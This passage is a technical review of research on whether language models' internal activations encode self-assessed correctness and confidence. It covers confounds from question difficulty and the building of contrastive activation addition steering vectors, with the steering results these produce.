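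Nikas and colleagues then fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B while penalizing changes to its activations outside the ambiguity directions. On a set of ambiguous questions, a smoothed version of ECE fell from 0.543 to 0.090. But ordinary fine-tuning reduced it to 0.127, and the same penalty with random directions reduced it to 0.136, so most of the improvement did not depend on the ambiguity directions. Nikas and colleagues did not compare these directions with directions for difficulty or uncertainty. A researcher could test whether correctness probes read ambiguity by removing the ambiguity directions from the activations and refitting the probe.

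### Question difficulty

Difficulty is the strongest rival explanation. It directly affects whether the model succeeds, and no single feature of a question measures it fully. The code-correctness study removed the effect of length but not of difficulty, and its 444 programming tasks came from easy, medium and hard tiers. If each tier held a third of the tasks and the model passed 85% of the easy ones, 35% of the medium and 5% of the hard, it would pass 42% overall, close to the actual 40%. A score based only on the tier would then have an AUROC of 0.87, almost the same as the probe's 0.88. The real pass rates by tier may be less extreme, but a high AUROC on tasks of mixed difficulty is weak evidence of self-assessment.

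Lugoloobi and colleagues fitted probes to the same activations to predict two measures for competition mathematics problems, an estimate of how hard people found each one and the model's own success rate. In GPT-OSS-20B, predicted and actual human difficulty had a rank correlation of 0.83 or 0.84 at every level of reasoning effort, while the correlation for the model's success rate never exceeded 0.58. Before answering, the model therefore represented how hard a problem is for people much more clearly than how hard it would be for the model itself.

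The looped-model study tested difficulty in logic puzzles. Its probe used activations averaged over the prompt and the first 48 tokens of reasoning, and the test included only answers that had not yet stated a conclusion. On the first set of puzzles, the probe's AUROC was 0.758, compared with 0.515 for token-probability confidence. On a second set, restricted to the two hardest levels, the comparison also included six facts about each puzzle, among them the length of the proof, the number of rules and which option was correct.

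| Information used, second set | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0.530 |
| Token probabilities and facts about the puzzle | 0.681 |
| Activations | 0.683 |
| All of these | 0.734 |

Most of the activations' apparent advantage over token probabilities disappeared once the comparison included the facts about the puzzle. Activations then improved AUROC by only 0.053, with a 95% interval from −0.006 to 0.109, so the true improvement could be zero. The probe may still use information other than difficulty, since two predictors can perform equally well while using different information.

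Mixed difficulty can also create false trends over time. *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) reports a probe AUROC of 0.84 after four tokens of reasoning. The probe's average accuracy fell later, but it stayed nearly constant within the groups of easy and hard questions. The model finished easy questions early, so the later averages came mostly from hard ones.

### The near-chance result in Gemma 4

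If probes applied before the model answers mostly detect question difficulty, they should do badly when questions vary little in difficulty. That may help explain a result from Kumaran, who tested Gemma 4 31B, an open model from Google, on 2,000 four-option factual questions. The best correctness probe had an AUROC of 0.53 before the model answered, compared with the 0.73 to 0.83 that Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues had measured before the answer on trivia.

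Kumaran considers the low figure unsurprising, because correctness is a property of an answer and the model had not yet given one. That can't be the whole explanation, because the model answered without randomness, so the prompt already determined the answer and whether it was right. Other studies also predict success well from the same stage.

The multiple-choice format is a more likely cause. Whether the model answers correctly depends on the wrong options as well as the question, since a model that couldn't produce the answer on its own may still be able to rule them out. Kumaran's prompt lists the options after the question, so if the activation came from the last word of the question, it was computed before the model processed the options.

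Lucky guesses also add noise, but not enough. Suppose the model gets 60% of answers right, near the middle of the 54% to 65% range for the four models Kumaran tested this way. If it knows some answers and guesses the rest with a 25% chance of success, it knows about 47% and guesses another 13% correctly. A probe that perfectly separated known answers from guesses would still have an AUROC of 0.89.

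The choice of questions probably matters too. They came from SimpleQA, which OpenAI built from short factual questions that were difficult for GPT-4. Trivia collections include both famous and obscure facts, so a probe can do well by detecting the famous ones. SimpleQA has fewer of these easy questions. Running the same questions on Gemma 4 with and without answer options would help separate these explanations.

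After the answer, the correctness probe's AUROC rose to about 0.66, roughly what Kumaran got by combining the model's stated and token-probability confidence. Kumaran later showed the model its answer and asked whether to give it to the user or abstain. A different probe, reading the same position as the correctness probe, predicted this decision with an AUROC of 0.94, up from 0.68 before the answer. The activations after the answer thus predicted whether the model would stand by its answer much better than they predicted whether the answer was right. A researcher who wants to read the model's own assessment may do better to fit a probe to such decisions than to correctness.

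### Predicting one model's errors from another's activations

When a second model processes the same question, its activations reflect the question's length, topic, wording and general difficulty, but not the first model's knowledge. Ashuach and colleagues used this to test whether probes detect information available only in a model's own activations. They fitted probes to predict the errors of three models of similar size, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 2 9B, from each model's own activations and from those of the other two. They took all the activations from the end of the question, before any answer.

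On the full test sets, a model's own activations had no consistent advantage over another model's. When the comparison included a larger model, Qwen3-32B, the difference in AUROC between a model's own probe and the best probe from another model ranged from −0.014 to +0.021 on factual questions. On mathematics questions, the other models' probes did as well or slightly better.

However, any two of the models both succeeded or both failed on about 80% of the factual questions and 75% of the mathematics problems, so a sign that Gemma will succeed is also a good sign that Llama will. Ashuach and colleagues therefore repeated the test, without refitting the probes, on the questions where exactly one of the two models was right. On factual questions, the model's own activations now gave better predictions in all nine combinations of the three original models and three datasets. The advantage appeared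 only about a quarter to two fifths of the way through the network, which fits the idea that the probe reads whether the model has recalled a fact.

The advantage is small. At the best layer, it was 0.03 to 0.08 in AUROC for the three smaller models, and the reported figures imply that probes on their own activations scored only about 0.53 to 0.59 on these questions. The test also puts the other model's activations at a disadvantage. Signs that the other model will succeed normally help to predict success, but here they predict failure, because one model is right exactly when the other is wrong. The result shows that activations contain some model-specific information, but it probably overstates how much.

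In mathematics, a model's own probe had no advantage even on these questions. On GSM1K, the other models' probes did better by 0.09 to 0.15 at the best layer for the smaller models, though each pairwise comparison used only 142 to 216 problems. The subjects plausibly differ because models learn different facts but tend to fail on the same calculations.

### Several attempts at the same problem

Comparing a right and a wrong attempt at the same problem controls for every feature of the question, including its difficulty. In the looped-model study, the probe gave the right attempt a higher score in 74% of 73 such pairs, compared with 52% for token probabilities and facts about the puzzle. But a classifier that only counted words in the same 48 tokens got 75%, so the information was also visible in the text.

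The probe's accuracy depended heavily on which attempt reached its conclusion first. In most pairs, the wrong attempt did. In a larger set of 237 pairs, the probe scored 76% on pairs of this kind and 52% on the rest, so it may have been detecting attempts that rush to a conclusion. The result was also hard to reproduce. Accuracy was 53% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and 57% on a closely related model, and neither figure was clearly different from chance.

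Miglani, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *A Heckler in the Hidden State*, made the same kind of comparison for diffusion language models, which write code by filling in a partly hidden sequence over several rounds. The comparison included only problems with at least one passing and one failing attempt. Across six models, difference-of-means probes ranked passing attempts above failing ones with peak AUROCs of about 0.68 to 0.82.

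A probe could still succeed by detecting the style of good code. To test this, the researchers made small changes to programs, such as replacing "<" with "<=", and compared versions that passed with versions that failed. One model's probe still separated them, with AUROCs of 0.67 and 0.69 on two benchmarks, so style may contribute to the signal but doesn't account for all of it.

The probes had no consistent advantage over the models' token probabilities. For DiffuCoder, the probe scored 0.842 and the best confidence measure 0.838, on only 19 problems. For Qwen2.5-Coder, which writes one token at a time, the probe scored 0.677 and the best confidence measure 0.703. Miglani and colleagues also chose the best layer using the same scores they reported, which favors the probe. Token probabilities come from the model too, so the probe may have been reading the model's own confidence, but if so,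 it added little to what those probabilities already provided.

### Transfer to new datasets

A probe should work on new subjects if it detects a general sense of "I know this", but not if it has only learned which trivia topics are hard. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues fitted a direction on trivia questions and tested it on five other question sets. The table gives AUROCs for this direction and for the classifier that used only the question's text.

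| Test questions | Llama 3.1 8B, probe | Llama 3.1 8B, text | Llama 3.3 70B, probe | Llama 3.3 70B, text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.76 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.71 | 0.58 |
| Countries of cities | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.88 | 0.67 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.57 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.86 | 0.53 | 0.84 | 0.45 |
| GSM8K word problems | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.57 |

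The direction transferred much better than the text classifier, so it captured more than which trivia topics are hard. Some models also answered "I don't know" without being asked to, and their activations on those questions lay further toward the "wrong" end of the direction than on questions they answered incorrectly. This suggests that the direction is related to the model's own behavior, although the same pattern would appear if those questions were just very obscure.

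The direction was close to useless on word problems but worked very well on sums such as 5 plus 2. The failure therefore seems to concern problems that need several steps, and the common summary that factual probes fail on mathematics is too broad. The failure doesn't mean that the activations lack the information, because probes fitted on GSM8K itself did reasonably well there. Directions fitted on the smaller datasets were mostly at right angles to one another, so at least some of them probably captured cues particular to one dataset.

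### Detecting a problem without predicting the error

A probe can also detect an error in the model's context and still fail to predict whether the final answer will be wrong. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) gave small Qwen and Llama models arithmetic problems with two to four steps, and replaced an earlier answer in the conversation with a wrong one. A linear probe distinguished corrupted conversations from clean ones with an AUROC above 0.98 in all five model variants. It also generalized to types of error that the researchers had left out of its training data, where its AUROC stayed above 0.91.

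Goel and colleagues then looked only at corrupted conversations and tested whether the probe's score predicted which ones would turn a right final answer into a wrong one. AUROC was between 0.47 and 0.53, no better than chance. The experiment has two weaknesses. The probe had learned to detect corruption, so another direction in the same activations might predict failure. Also, few answers changed from right to wrong. The models solved 23% to 31% of the clean problems, and corruption lowered this by four to eight percentage points. The safest conclusion is that information about a mistake in the context isn't itself an assessment of the answer.

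Probes fitted to correctness also miss some failures. Subhnil and colleagues restarted their Qwen3 models from many points in each failed piece of reasoning to see whether they could still reach the right answer. In some attempts, the models could not solve the problem even from the start. In others, they could have succeeded until a particular step ruined the attempt. In near misses, success stayed possible throughout. The researchers counted a failure as missed if the probe gave the final answer at least a 50% chance of being right. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the probe missed 81% of the attempts ruined by a single step and 47% of the near misses.

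The probe missed wrong answers to problems beyond the model's ability about as often as it missed wrong answers caused by a single bad step. A probe that read only difficulty should have caught the errors on those harder problems most easily, so this is some evidence against the difficulty explanation. Attempts that fail because of one step may contain more visible hesitation, while a model that goes wrong and never recovers may write a consistent argument for its wrong answer.

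The first probe scored a ruined attempt higher than a near miss 76% of the time. Subhnil and colleagues trained a second probe on the same activations, partly using how often restarted attempts succeeded, and it scored the ruined attempt higher only 40% of the time. The probes' training also differed in several other ways, so the cause is unclear. But if two reasonable probes can extract opposite rankings from the same activations, neither ranking can simply be called the model's own view.

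### When is an internal state a belief?

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four conditions for treating what a probe finds as belief-like: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. An internal state can meet each condition to a greater or lesser degree.

Accuracy means that the state should usually match the facts, just as a thermometer must usually be right to represent the temperature. One objection is that beliefs can be false. Suppose a model has learned a wrong date and gives it every time. If it has any view of its answer, it presumably takes the answer to be right, but a correctness probe is accurate here only if it outputs "wrong". The better a probe gets at detecting such misconceptions, the less its output can be the model's own assessment. One reply is to require accuracy only on subjects the model has had a good chance to learn.

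Coherence means that the state should follow the rules of logic and probability. If a model assigns 80% probability to a statement, it should assign 20% to its negation, and rewording the statement should not change that probability. Azaria and Mitchell's classifier did badly here, because it failed on sentences containing "not". But people are often incoherent and still have beliefs, so perfect coherence can't be required. Coherence is also too easy to achieve by accident, because many features other than truth take opposite values for a statement and its negation.

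Uniformity requires the same kind of representation to work across subjects. Otherwise a researcher could combine a different probe for each topic and call the result a belief. The trivia direction meets this condition fairly well for factual questions but fails on word problems. A critic could answer that a model need not store all its beliefs in the same way, so separate directions for recalled facts and for calculations might both represent genuine beliefs.

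A model uses an internal state only if that state affects what the model does. A probe alone can't show this, because activations can contain information that doesn't influence the output, so researchers have to change the activations and observe the effect. *Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?* (2026) reports that steering along a difficulty probe's direction changed the probe's reading but not the length of the model's reasoning. This suggests that the model did not use that direction to set the length of its reasoning. However, the test covered only one steering strength and one behavior, and the study found that difficulty was spread over many directions, so the model might have used others.

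A positive result can also be misleading. A large enough change may push activations into a state that never occurs in normal operation, and the model's response would then be weak evidence of how it usually works.

Other objections apply to the whole approach. Some philosophers hold that believing something means being disposed to speak and act in certain ways, so a system could have beliefs without any single internal state that corresponds to them. A belief about one's own answer also requires more than a belief about the world. A model could represent that Paris is the capital of France without representing that its answer "Paris" is right. A probe could then predict correctness from how strongly the model represents the fact, even if the model has no assessment of its answer.

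## How does contrastive activation addition build and apply a steering vector?

Contrastive activation addition (CAA) builds a steering vector by taking the average difference between a model's activations on two contrasting sets of examples. The researcher then adds a multiple of this vector to the model's activations while it generates text, without changing its weights.

### From one pair of prompts to hundreds

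CAA developed from a simpler method, activation addition, which Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*. Activation addition needs only two prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate". The researcher pads them to the same number of tokens, runs the model on each, and subtracts one set of activations from the other at a chosen layer. The researcher then multiplies the difference by a coefficient, adds it to the activations near the start of a new prompt at the same layer, and lets the remaining layers run as usual. Given "I hate you because", the unsteered model continued with an insult, while the model steered with the "Love" minus "Hate" vector produced "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever".

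A single pair makes a noisy vector, because two prompts always differ in more ways than the researcher intends. "Love" and "Hate" also differ in how common they are and in the phrases they usually appear in, and these differences go into the vector. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) reduced this noise in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* by averaging over 290 to 1,000 pairs for each behaviour. (Later papers often cite this work as Rimsky et al., because the version published in 2024 lists the first author as Nina Rimsky.) They tested seven behaviours, including refusal, hallucination and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), on the 7- and 13-billion-parameter chat versions of Meta's Llama 2.

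Each pair consists of one question with two options, written out twice. One copy ends with the letter of the option that shows the behaviour, and the other ends with the letter of the opposite option. The two texts therefore differ by a single token. The steering vector is the average difference between the activations at that token:

$$v = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bigl(h_i^{+} - h_i^{-}\bigr)$$

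Here $h_i^{+}$ and $h_i^{-}$ are the activations for the two copies of question $i$ at one layer.

Activations at the answer letter "A" always differ from those at "B", so if option A always showed the behaviour, the vector would include the difference between the letters. If A shows the behaviour in half of the pairs and B in the other half, the letter differences have opposite signs and cancel when averaged. Any other difference that always accompanies the behaviour stays in the vector.

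During generation, CAA adds $\alpha v$ at every token position after the user's prompt. The steering strength $\alpha$ can be positive or negative. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the average probability of choosing the hallucinated answer was 54% without steering, 78% with $\alpha = 1$ and 42% with $\alpha = -1$. Six of the seven behaviours increased when Panickssery and colleagues added the vector and decreased when they subtracted it. The seventh, sycophancy, fell slightly in both cases.

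### The version for confidence

Researchers have applied the same idea to confidence. *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations* (2025) reports that a single direction controls how much uncertainty a model expresses in its wording, and uses that direction for steering. Miao and Ungar built a vector for numerical confidence. They asked a model to rate from 0 to 100 how confident it was that it could solve a problem, without solving it, and presented each problem in 11 framings. Ten framings added a note to the request, and the last added nothing. Five of them show the range:

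| Content of the note | Confidence it was meant to produce |
|---|---|
| Assume you are likely wrong, and stay below 20 for most problems | 10–20% |
| Be very cautious, and stay below 30 unless very sure of every step | 25–35% |
| Match your confidence to the probability of being right | Variable |
| You are capable, so do not underestimate yourself | 60–80% |
| No note | 95–100% |

For every question and framing, they recorded the activation at the last token of the prompt and the confidence the model then stated. They put framings that produced more than 75% in a high set, $H_q$, and framings that produced less than 25% in a low set, $L_q$. They ignored the framings in between, and dropped any question that didn't have at least one framing in each set. The steering vector is an average of averages:

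$$\delta_q = \frac{1}{|H_q|}\sum_{k\in H_q} h_{q,k} - \frac{1}{|L_q|}\sum_{k\in L_q} h_{q,k}, \qquad v = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q\in Q}\delta_q$$

Here $h_{q,k}$ is the activation for question $q$ under framing $k$, and $Q$ is the set of questions that remain.

Suppose there are two questions and activations have two entries. If the differences are (2, 1) and (2, 3), the steering vector is their average, (2, 2), whose length is about 2.83. Miao and Ungar rescale the vector to the average length, or norm, of the activations at that layer. If this norm is 10, the rescaled vector is about (7.07, 7.07). A steering strength of 0.25 moves the model's activation by about (1.77, 1.77), and a strength of −0.25 moves it equally far in the opposite direction.

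The rescaling makes $\alpha$ easy to interpret, because an $\alpha$ of 0.25 always moves the activation by a quarter of a typical activation's length. But it discards the size of the difference that the framings produced. In the example, that difference corresponds to an $\alpha$ of 0.28, so an $\alpha$ of 0.75 moves the activation more than two and a half times as far as the framings did.

Subtracting within each question keeps difficulty out of the vector, because difficulty is the same for that question's high-rated and low-rated activations and cancels out. Suppose an easy question gets high ratings under eight framings and a low rating under one, while a hard question gets the reverse. If the researcher pooled the prompts, the easy question would supply eight of the nine high-rated activations and one of the nine low-rated ones. The vector would then partly point from hard questions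 to easy ones.

### Layer, position and scale

CAA works best at a layer where the model already represents the behaviour but has not finished using that information. In the smaller, 32-layer Llama 2 model, Panickssery and colleagues found that activations for refusing and complying answers separated suddenly at layer 10. They then tried multipliers of −1 and 1 at every layer and measured the effect on 50 held-out questions. Layer 13 and its neighbours had the largest effect. A vector built at layer 13 also worked when added at other layers, but its effect dropped steeply around layer 17.

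Comparisons between layers can mislead because activations grow longer as they pass through the network, so a steering vector of fixed length has a smaller relative effect in later layers. A vector of length 5 is 25% as long as an activation of length 20, but only 5% as long as one of length 100. Panickssery and colleagues did not adjust for this growth and acknowledge that it could have skewed their choice of layer. The growth may also explain part of the drop around layer 17.

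Miao and Ungar rescaled their vectors separately at each layer, which avoids this problem. They used validation questions to choose layer 21 of 28 for Qwen2.5-7B, 24 of 32 for Llama 3.1 8B and 27 of 32 for Mistral-7B. These are much later than layer 13 of 32, perhaps because the vector acts on a number that the model is about to write.

The researcher must also decide which tokens to steer. Miao and Ungar compared steering the last token of the prompt, every generated token, and both. Steering the generated tokens gave the most stable results. In this set-up the model generates only its confidence rating, so the vector acts while the model writes that number.

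In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) compared steering at different positions in more detail. They used Gemma 3 27B, a Google model with 62 layers. They gave it a trivia question and its own earlier answer, and asked it to choose one of ten confidence ratings, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". Steering at the line break right after the answer had the most effect at layers 21 to 25, while steering at the last token before the rating had the most effect at layers 30 to 35. This order fits their conclusion that the model assesses its answer right after writing it, then retrieves that assessment when it states a rating.

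Steering one token after the line break had no effect, even though a linear probe could read the model's stated confidence there. A position that works well for a probe may therefore be useless for steering. The model can carry information about its confidence at many tokens and use only a few of them when it writes the rating.

Studies also use very different steering strengths. Kumaran and colleagues mostly added vectors 6% and 15% as long as the activation, at a single token. In their main steering experiments, Miao and Ungar added vectors 25% to 75% as long as the activation, at every generated token. Values of $\alpha$ from different papers are therefore comparable only if the papers scale their vectors the same way. Large multipliers degrade the text, which limits how strongly a researcher can steer the model.

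At any given scale, CAA adds the same vector to every activation. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) identifies this as a major limitation, because CAA does not adjust for how much of the behaviour is already present. For example, it adds the same vector whether the model is about to state 90% confidence or 30%.

*A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (Im and Li, 2025) tested CAA on seven behaviours. On questions where the unsteered model already favoured the target answer, adding the vector made that answer less likely for all seven, by 7 to 53 percentage points. CAA still did well overall because its gains on the other questions were larger. The paper did not test confidence, but its result is a reason to check whether adding a confidence vector raises confidence that is already high.

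### Mean differences and principal components

Im and Li also prove that if a researcher adds the same vector to every negative example, the average difference brings the examples closest to their positive partners, measured by mean squared distance. For example, if two pairs have differences of (2, 1) and (2, 3), adding the average, (2, 2), misses each partner by 1, so the mean squared distance is 1. Adding (2, 1) matches the first partner exactly but misses the second by 2, so the mean squared distance is 2. The proof concerns distances between activations, so it does not guarantee that the average difference has the largest effect on the model's output.

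The main alternative is principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most. Representation engineering, a family of methods introduced in 2023, applies PCA to the differences between paired activations. This can pick out the wrong feature. For example, if the differences are (2, 1) and (2, 3), PCA returns (0, 1) because only the second entry varies. It ignores the first entry, which is the same for both pairs. PCA also doesn't determine which end of its direction is positive, so the researcher has to work that out separately.

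Im and Li compared four methods on a 7-billion-parameter Llama chat model. They used layer 13 for all four and chose each method's best multiplier on validation questions. The table shows their results averaged over the seven behaviours. A good vector should make the target answer likely when added and unlikely when subtracted.

| Method | Probability of target answer, vector added | Vector subtracted |
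|---|---|---|
| Mean difference (CAA) | 71% | 23% |
| Weights of a trained classifier | 56% | 33% |
| PCA of the differences | 53% | 42% |
| PCA of all the activations | 53% | 45% |

The mean difference was clearly the best on these questions, but the comparison exaggerates its lead over the classifier. The two methods found similar directions for the behaviour that Im and Li plotted, but the classifier's vector was much shorter and was multiplied by at most 3. When the model wrote free-form answers, the classifier's vector had a larger effect than the mean difference for three of the seven behaviours.

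The PCA result may also depend on whether the researcher first subtracts the average from the data. PCA normally includes this step, but here the average is the vector that CAA uses. Without the subtraction, PCA on the two example differences would give a direction less than 4 degrees from (2, 2). This could explain why PCA and mean differences produced similar vectors in earlier work cited by Panickssery and colleagues.

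### Reading and steering directions

A classifier's weights can be excellent for reading a property and poor for changing it. Suppose activations for high and low confidence differ on average by (1, 1). Within each group the two entries vary independently, with a variance of 4 for the first and 0.25 for the second. If both groups follow bell curves, the best linear classifier divides each difference by the variance of that entry:

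$$w = \left(\frac{1}{4}, \frac{1}{0.25}\right) = (0.25,\ 4)$$

The classifier gives the second entry 16 times as much weight as the first, because the low noise in that entry makes the difference of 1 easier to detect. The classifier's direction is about 41 degrees from the mean difference.

Steering by adding (1, 1) moves a typical low-confidence activation to the high-confidence average and raises the classifier's score by 4.25. A push of only (0.07, 1.06) along the classifier's direction raises the score by the same amount. The classifier then labels the activation "high confidence", even though the activation's first entry has hardly changed. Both pushes will work if later layers rely on the second entry to produce the stated number, but if they rely on the first, the smaller push will barely change the model's answer. Only a steering experiment can show which entry the model uses.

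Experiments have found gaps of this kind. Marks and Tegmark recommend correcting for covariance when the aim is prediction, but they found that the plain difference of means classified true and false statements about as well as logistic regression and had more effect on the model's output. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) reports a more extreme case. An ordinary regression probe with no penalty on its weights predicted held-out data very well, but moving activations along its direction had no effect. Its direction was 85 to 90 degrees from one found by searching for interventions that change the output. A ridge probe, which penalizes large weights, came within 26 to 29 degrees of that direction. This fits with the fact that a larger penalty turns a probe's direction toward the difference of means.

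The size of the gap also depends on the behaviour. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) measured the angle between the best direction for detecting a behaviour and the best one for controlling it. The angle was close to zero for response format but about 83 degrees for hallucination. Confidence is closer to hallucination than to response format, so even a good correctness probe is a doubtful source of steering vectors.

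### What the framings add to the vector

Subtracting within each question controls for difficulty and topic, since these are the same on both sides of the subtraction. Miao and Ungar write that it also controls for prompt framing, but it can't, because the framing is what varies. Each framing of a question falls into the high set, the low set or neither, so the two sets never contain the same prompt.

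The low and high sets also contain different kinds of framing. A framing enters the low set only if it produces a rating below 25%, and the notes most likely to do this are instructions to give low ratings. The high set probably consists mostly of the plain request and the notes that encourage the model to trust itself. The vector may therefore encode the difference between following an instruction to give a low number and having no such instruction. It could also encode the prompt's length or cautionary tone. Averaging over more questions does not remove these differences, because they are the same for nearly every question.

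The number raises a similar problem. At the last token of the prompt, the model is about to write its rating, and its activation in the late layers increasingly reflects the next token. Because high confidence always goes with high numbers, the vector may partly encode "write a number in the nineties". Panickssery and colleagues' method can cancel the effect of the letters A and B because either letter can stand for the behaviour. A researcher could do the same here by reversing the scale in half of the prompts, so that 0 means certain to be right.

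Successful steering would not rule out these explanations, because a vector that encodes an instruction to sound unsure should lower stated confidence, just as the written instruction does. A better test would be to build a second vector using notes with instructions to give low or high ratings to something unrelated, such as how interesting a problem is. If the two vectors pointed in nearly the same direction, both would mostly encode obedience or the size of the number.

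It is also unclear which contrast produced the published steering results. The methods section describes the 11 framings and the cut-offs of 75% and 25%, but the results section describes vectors built from the top and bottom quarters of stated confidence. If those quarters came from different questions, the vector could again reflect question difficulty.

### Contrasts without instructions

A researcher can avoid the instructions by using one prompt for every question and sorting the examples by the confidence the model states. Kumaran and colleagues did this with Gemma 3 27B. From 3,000 trivia questions, they took 25 answers that the model rated "Almost certain" and 25 that it rated "No chance", and subtracted the second group's average activation from the first group's. All 50 answers were correct, so the vector can't simply represent the difference between right and wrong answers.

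They also had GPT-4o-mini check the answers for words such as "maybe" and "probably", and it found none. The vector taken at the line break after the answer should also contain little about which number or phrase to write, because the model has not yet processed the request for a confidence rating at that point.

But this design holds the prompt fixed and uses different questions in the two groups, while Miao and Ungar's does the opposite. A correct answer that the model rates "No chance" probably belongs to an obscure or oddly worded question, so the vector may partly reflect obscurity, topic or wording. With only 25 examples in each group, chance differences between the groups also affect the vector.

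Researchers can balance some of the features that vary between the two groups of examples. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) builds its vector from multiple-choice questions, again with 25 examples in each group. It sorts the questions by the gap between the model's confidence in its best option and its confidence in abstaining. No option accounts for more than 28% of the answers in either group, so the vector doesn't pick up a preference for one option.

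Another approach is to remove an unwanted component after building the vector. Kumaran made one vector from the 100 answers with the highest stated confidence and the 100 with the lowest, and a second in the same way from token-probability confidence. If $v$ is the first vector and $u$ the second, the part of $v$ that is perpendicular to $u$ is

$$v_{\perp} = v - \frac{v\cdot u}{u\cdot u}\,u$$

Steering with $v_{\perp}$ tests whether stated confidence has an effect that does not depend on the token-probability direction. The length of $v_{\perp}$ relative to $v$ depends on the cosine similarity between $v$ and that direction, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. In Gemma 4 31B, the similarity was 0.35 to 0.48 at the layers Kumaran steered, so $v_{\perp}$ kept about 90% of the length of $v$. In Gemma 3 27B, it reached about 0.80, which would leave 60%, and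 Kumaran did not steer with $v_{\perp}$ because it would have been hard to interpret.

No study described here holds both the question and the prompt fixed. Activations at the end of the prompt would then be the same, because identical text always produces the same activation. A researcher could instead use activations from after the answer. They could sample several answers to one question, ask the model to rate each, and subtract the activations that follow low-rated answers from those that follow high-rated ones. Because the answers would still differ, the researcher would need to compare ones that are equally correct and similar in length.

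## What does a confidence vector do to the confidence a model states?

Adding a confidence vector raises the confidence a model states, and subtracting the vector lowers it. Miao and Ungar found this in all 12 combinations of model and dataset they tested, although the size of the effect varied widely.

Three base models were steered as each rated its confidence, from 0 to 100, that it could solve a problem it had not yet attempted. The table shows average stated confidence, in percent, at five of the seven steering strengths. At a strength of 0.25, the added vector is a quarter as long as a typical activation.

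| Model | Dataset | −0.75 | −0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | MATH | 18.2 | 37.4 | 45.3 | 55.1 | 85.8 |
| | TriviaQA | 17.8 | 30.6 | 48.1 | 56.5 | 87.7 |
| | TruthfulQA | 38.7 | 49.3 | 51.8 | 56.8 | 85.9 |
| | MMLU | 18.9 | 28.3 | 48.5 | 65.6 | 88.3 |
| Mistral-7B | MATH | 23.1 | 57.2 | 64.7 | 64.7 | 99.0 |
| | TriviaQA | 34.5 | 42.8 | 56.2 | 67.1 | 94.5 |
| | TruthfulQA | 24.0 | 41.5 | 54.2 | 77.5 | 92.6 |
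| | MMLU | 25.8 | 45.6 | 60.0 | 60.8 | 97.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | MATH | 29.3 | 48.6 | 66.0 | 82.1 | 92.5 |
| | TriviaQA | 45.5 | 55.5 | 60.6 | 63.5 | 67.8 |
| | TruthfulQA | 52.6 | 56.3 | 60.2 | 61.4 | 64.1 |
| | MMLU | 62.2 | 66.3 | 66.6 | 71.3 | 77.0 |

Miao and Ungar describe the relationship as approximately linear. That fits Llama on MATH reasonably well, where each step of 0.25 added 8 to 16 points. It fits Mistral on MATH less well, because going from 0 to 0.25 had no effect and the next step added 24 points.

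### The narrow range in Qwen

Between the two extremes, Qwen's confidence moved by 63 points on MATH but only 22 on TriviaQA, 15 on MMLU and 12 on TruthfulQA. The other two models moved by 47 to 76 points on every dataset. Miao and Ungar attribute Qwen's smaller shifts to its higher starting confidence, which left less room to rise. When they collected the activations, Qwen's ratings were 15 to 20 points higher than the other models'.

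Limited room for Qwen's confidence to rise does not explain the steering results well. Without steering, Qwen's confidence was at most seven points higher than Mistral's on any dataset, yet steering raised Mistral's above 92% on all four. Limited room to rise also can't explain why subtracting the vector lowered Qwen's confidence on TruthfulQA by only eight points.

Another possibility is that Qwen strongly favored particular ratings. Suppose a model gives one rating a probability of 95% and a lower rating 5%. A vector that shifts the gap between their raw scores by 2 in favor of the lower rating reduces the higher rating's probability to 72%, so the model still usually gives the higher rating. If the two ratings had started at 50% each, the same shift would have reduced the higher rating's probability to 12%.

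Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi (2026), in *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence*, found an effect of this kind in Qwen3-4B, a newer and smaller model. They gave it short puzzles about, for example, which box holds a pencil. In some, the clues left the answer open, but the model wrote that the pencil "is" in a particular box instead of "might be". They identified 20 internal features that push the model toward uncertain wording, and amplifying these features corrected 32 of 34 such errors. But when the model had to rate its certainty from 1 to 5, tripling the same features corrected only one of 241 overconfident ratings. The model had given the top rating an average probability of 95% in those 241 cases.

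The cause of the narrow range is still unclear, because Mazzaccara and colleagues used a different model and a different kind of intervention, and Miao and Ungar do not report how concentrated Qwen's ratings were.

### Vectors from other datasets and from base models

To test whether a confidence vector captures more than something about mathematics problems, Miao and Ungar built vectors from MATH alone and applied them to the other three datasets, including trivia. Raising the steering strength from −0.75 to 0.75 increased Llama's average confidence from about 5% to 76% and Mistral's from about 11% to 86%, but Qwen's rose by only 10 to 12 points on each dataset. The evidence for a general confidence direction is good for Llama and Mistral but weaker for Qwen.

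These results are not directly comparable with those in the first table. Without steering (a strength of 0), Llama's confidence on MMLU was 48.5% in the first experiment and 18.7% in this one, so something other than the vector must have differed, such as the prompt or the choice of questions.

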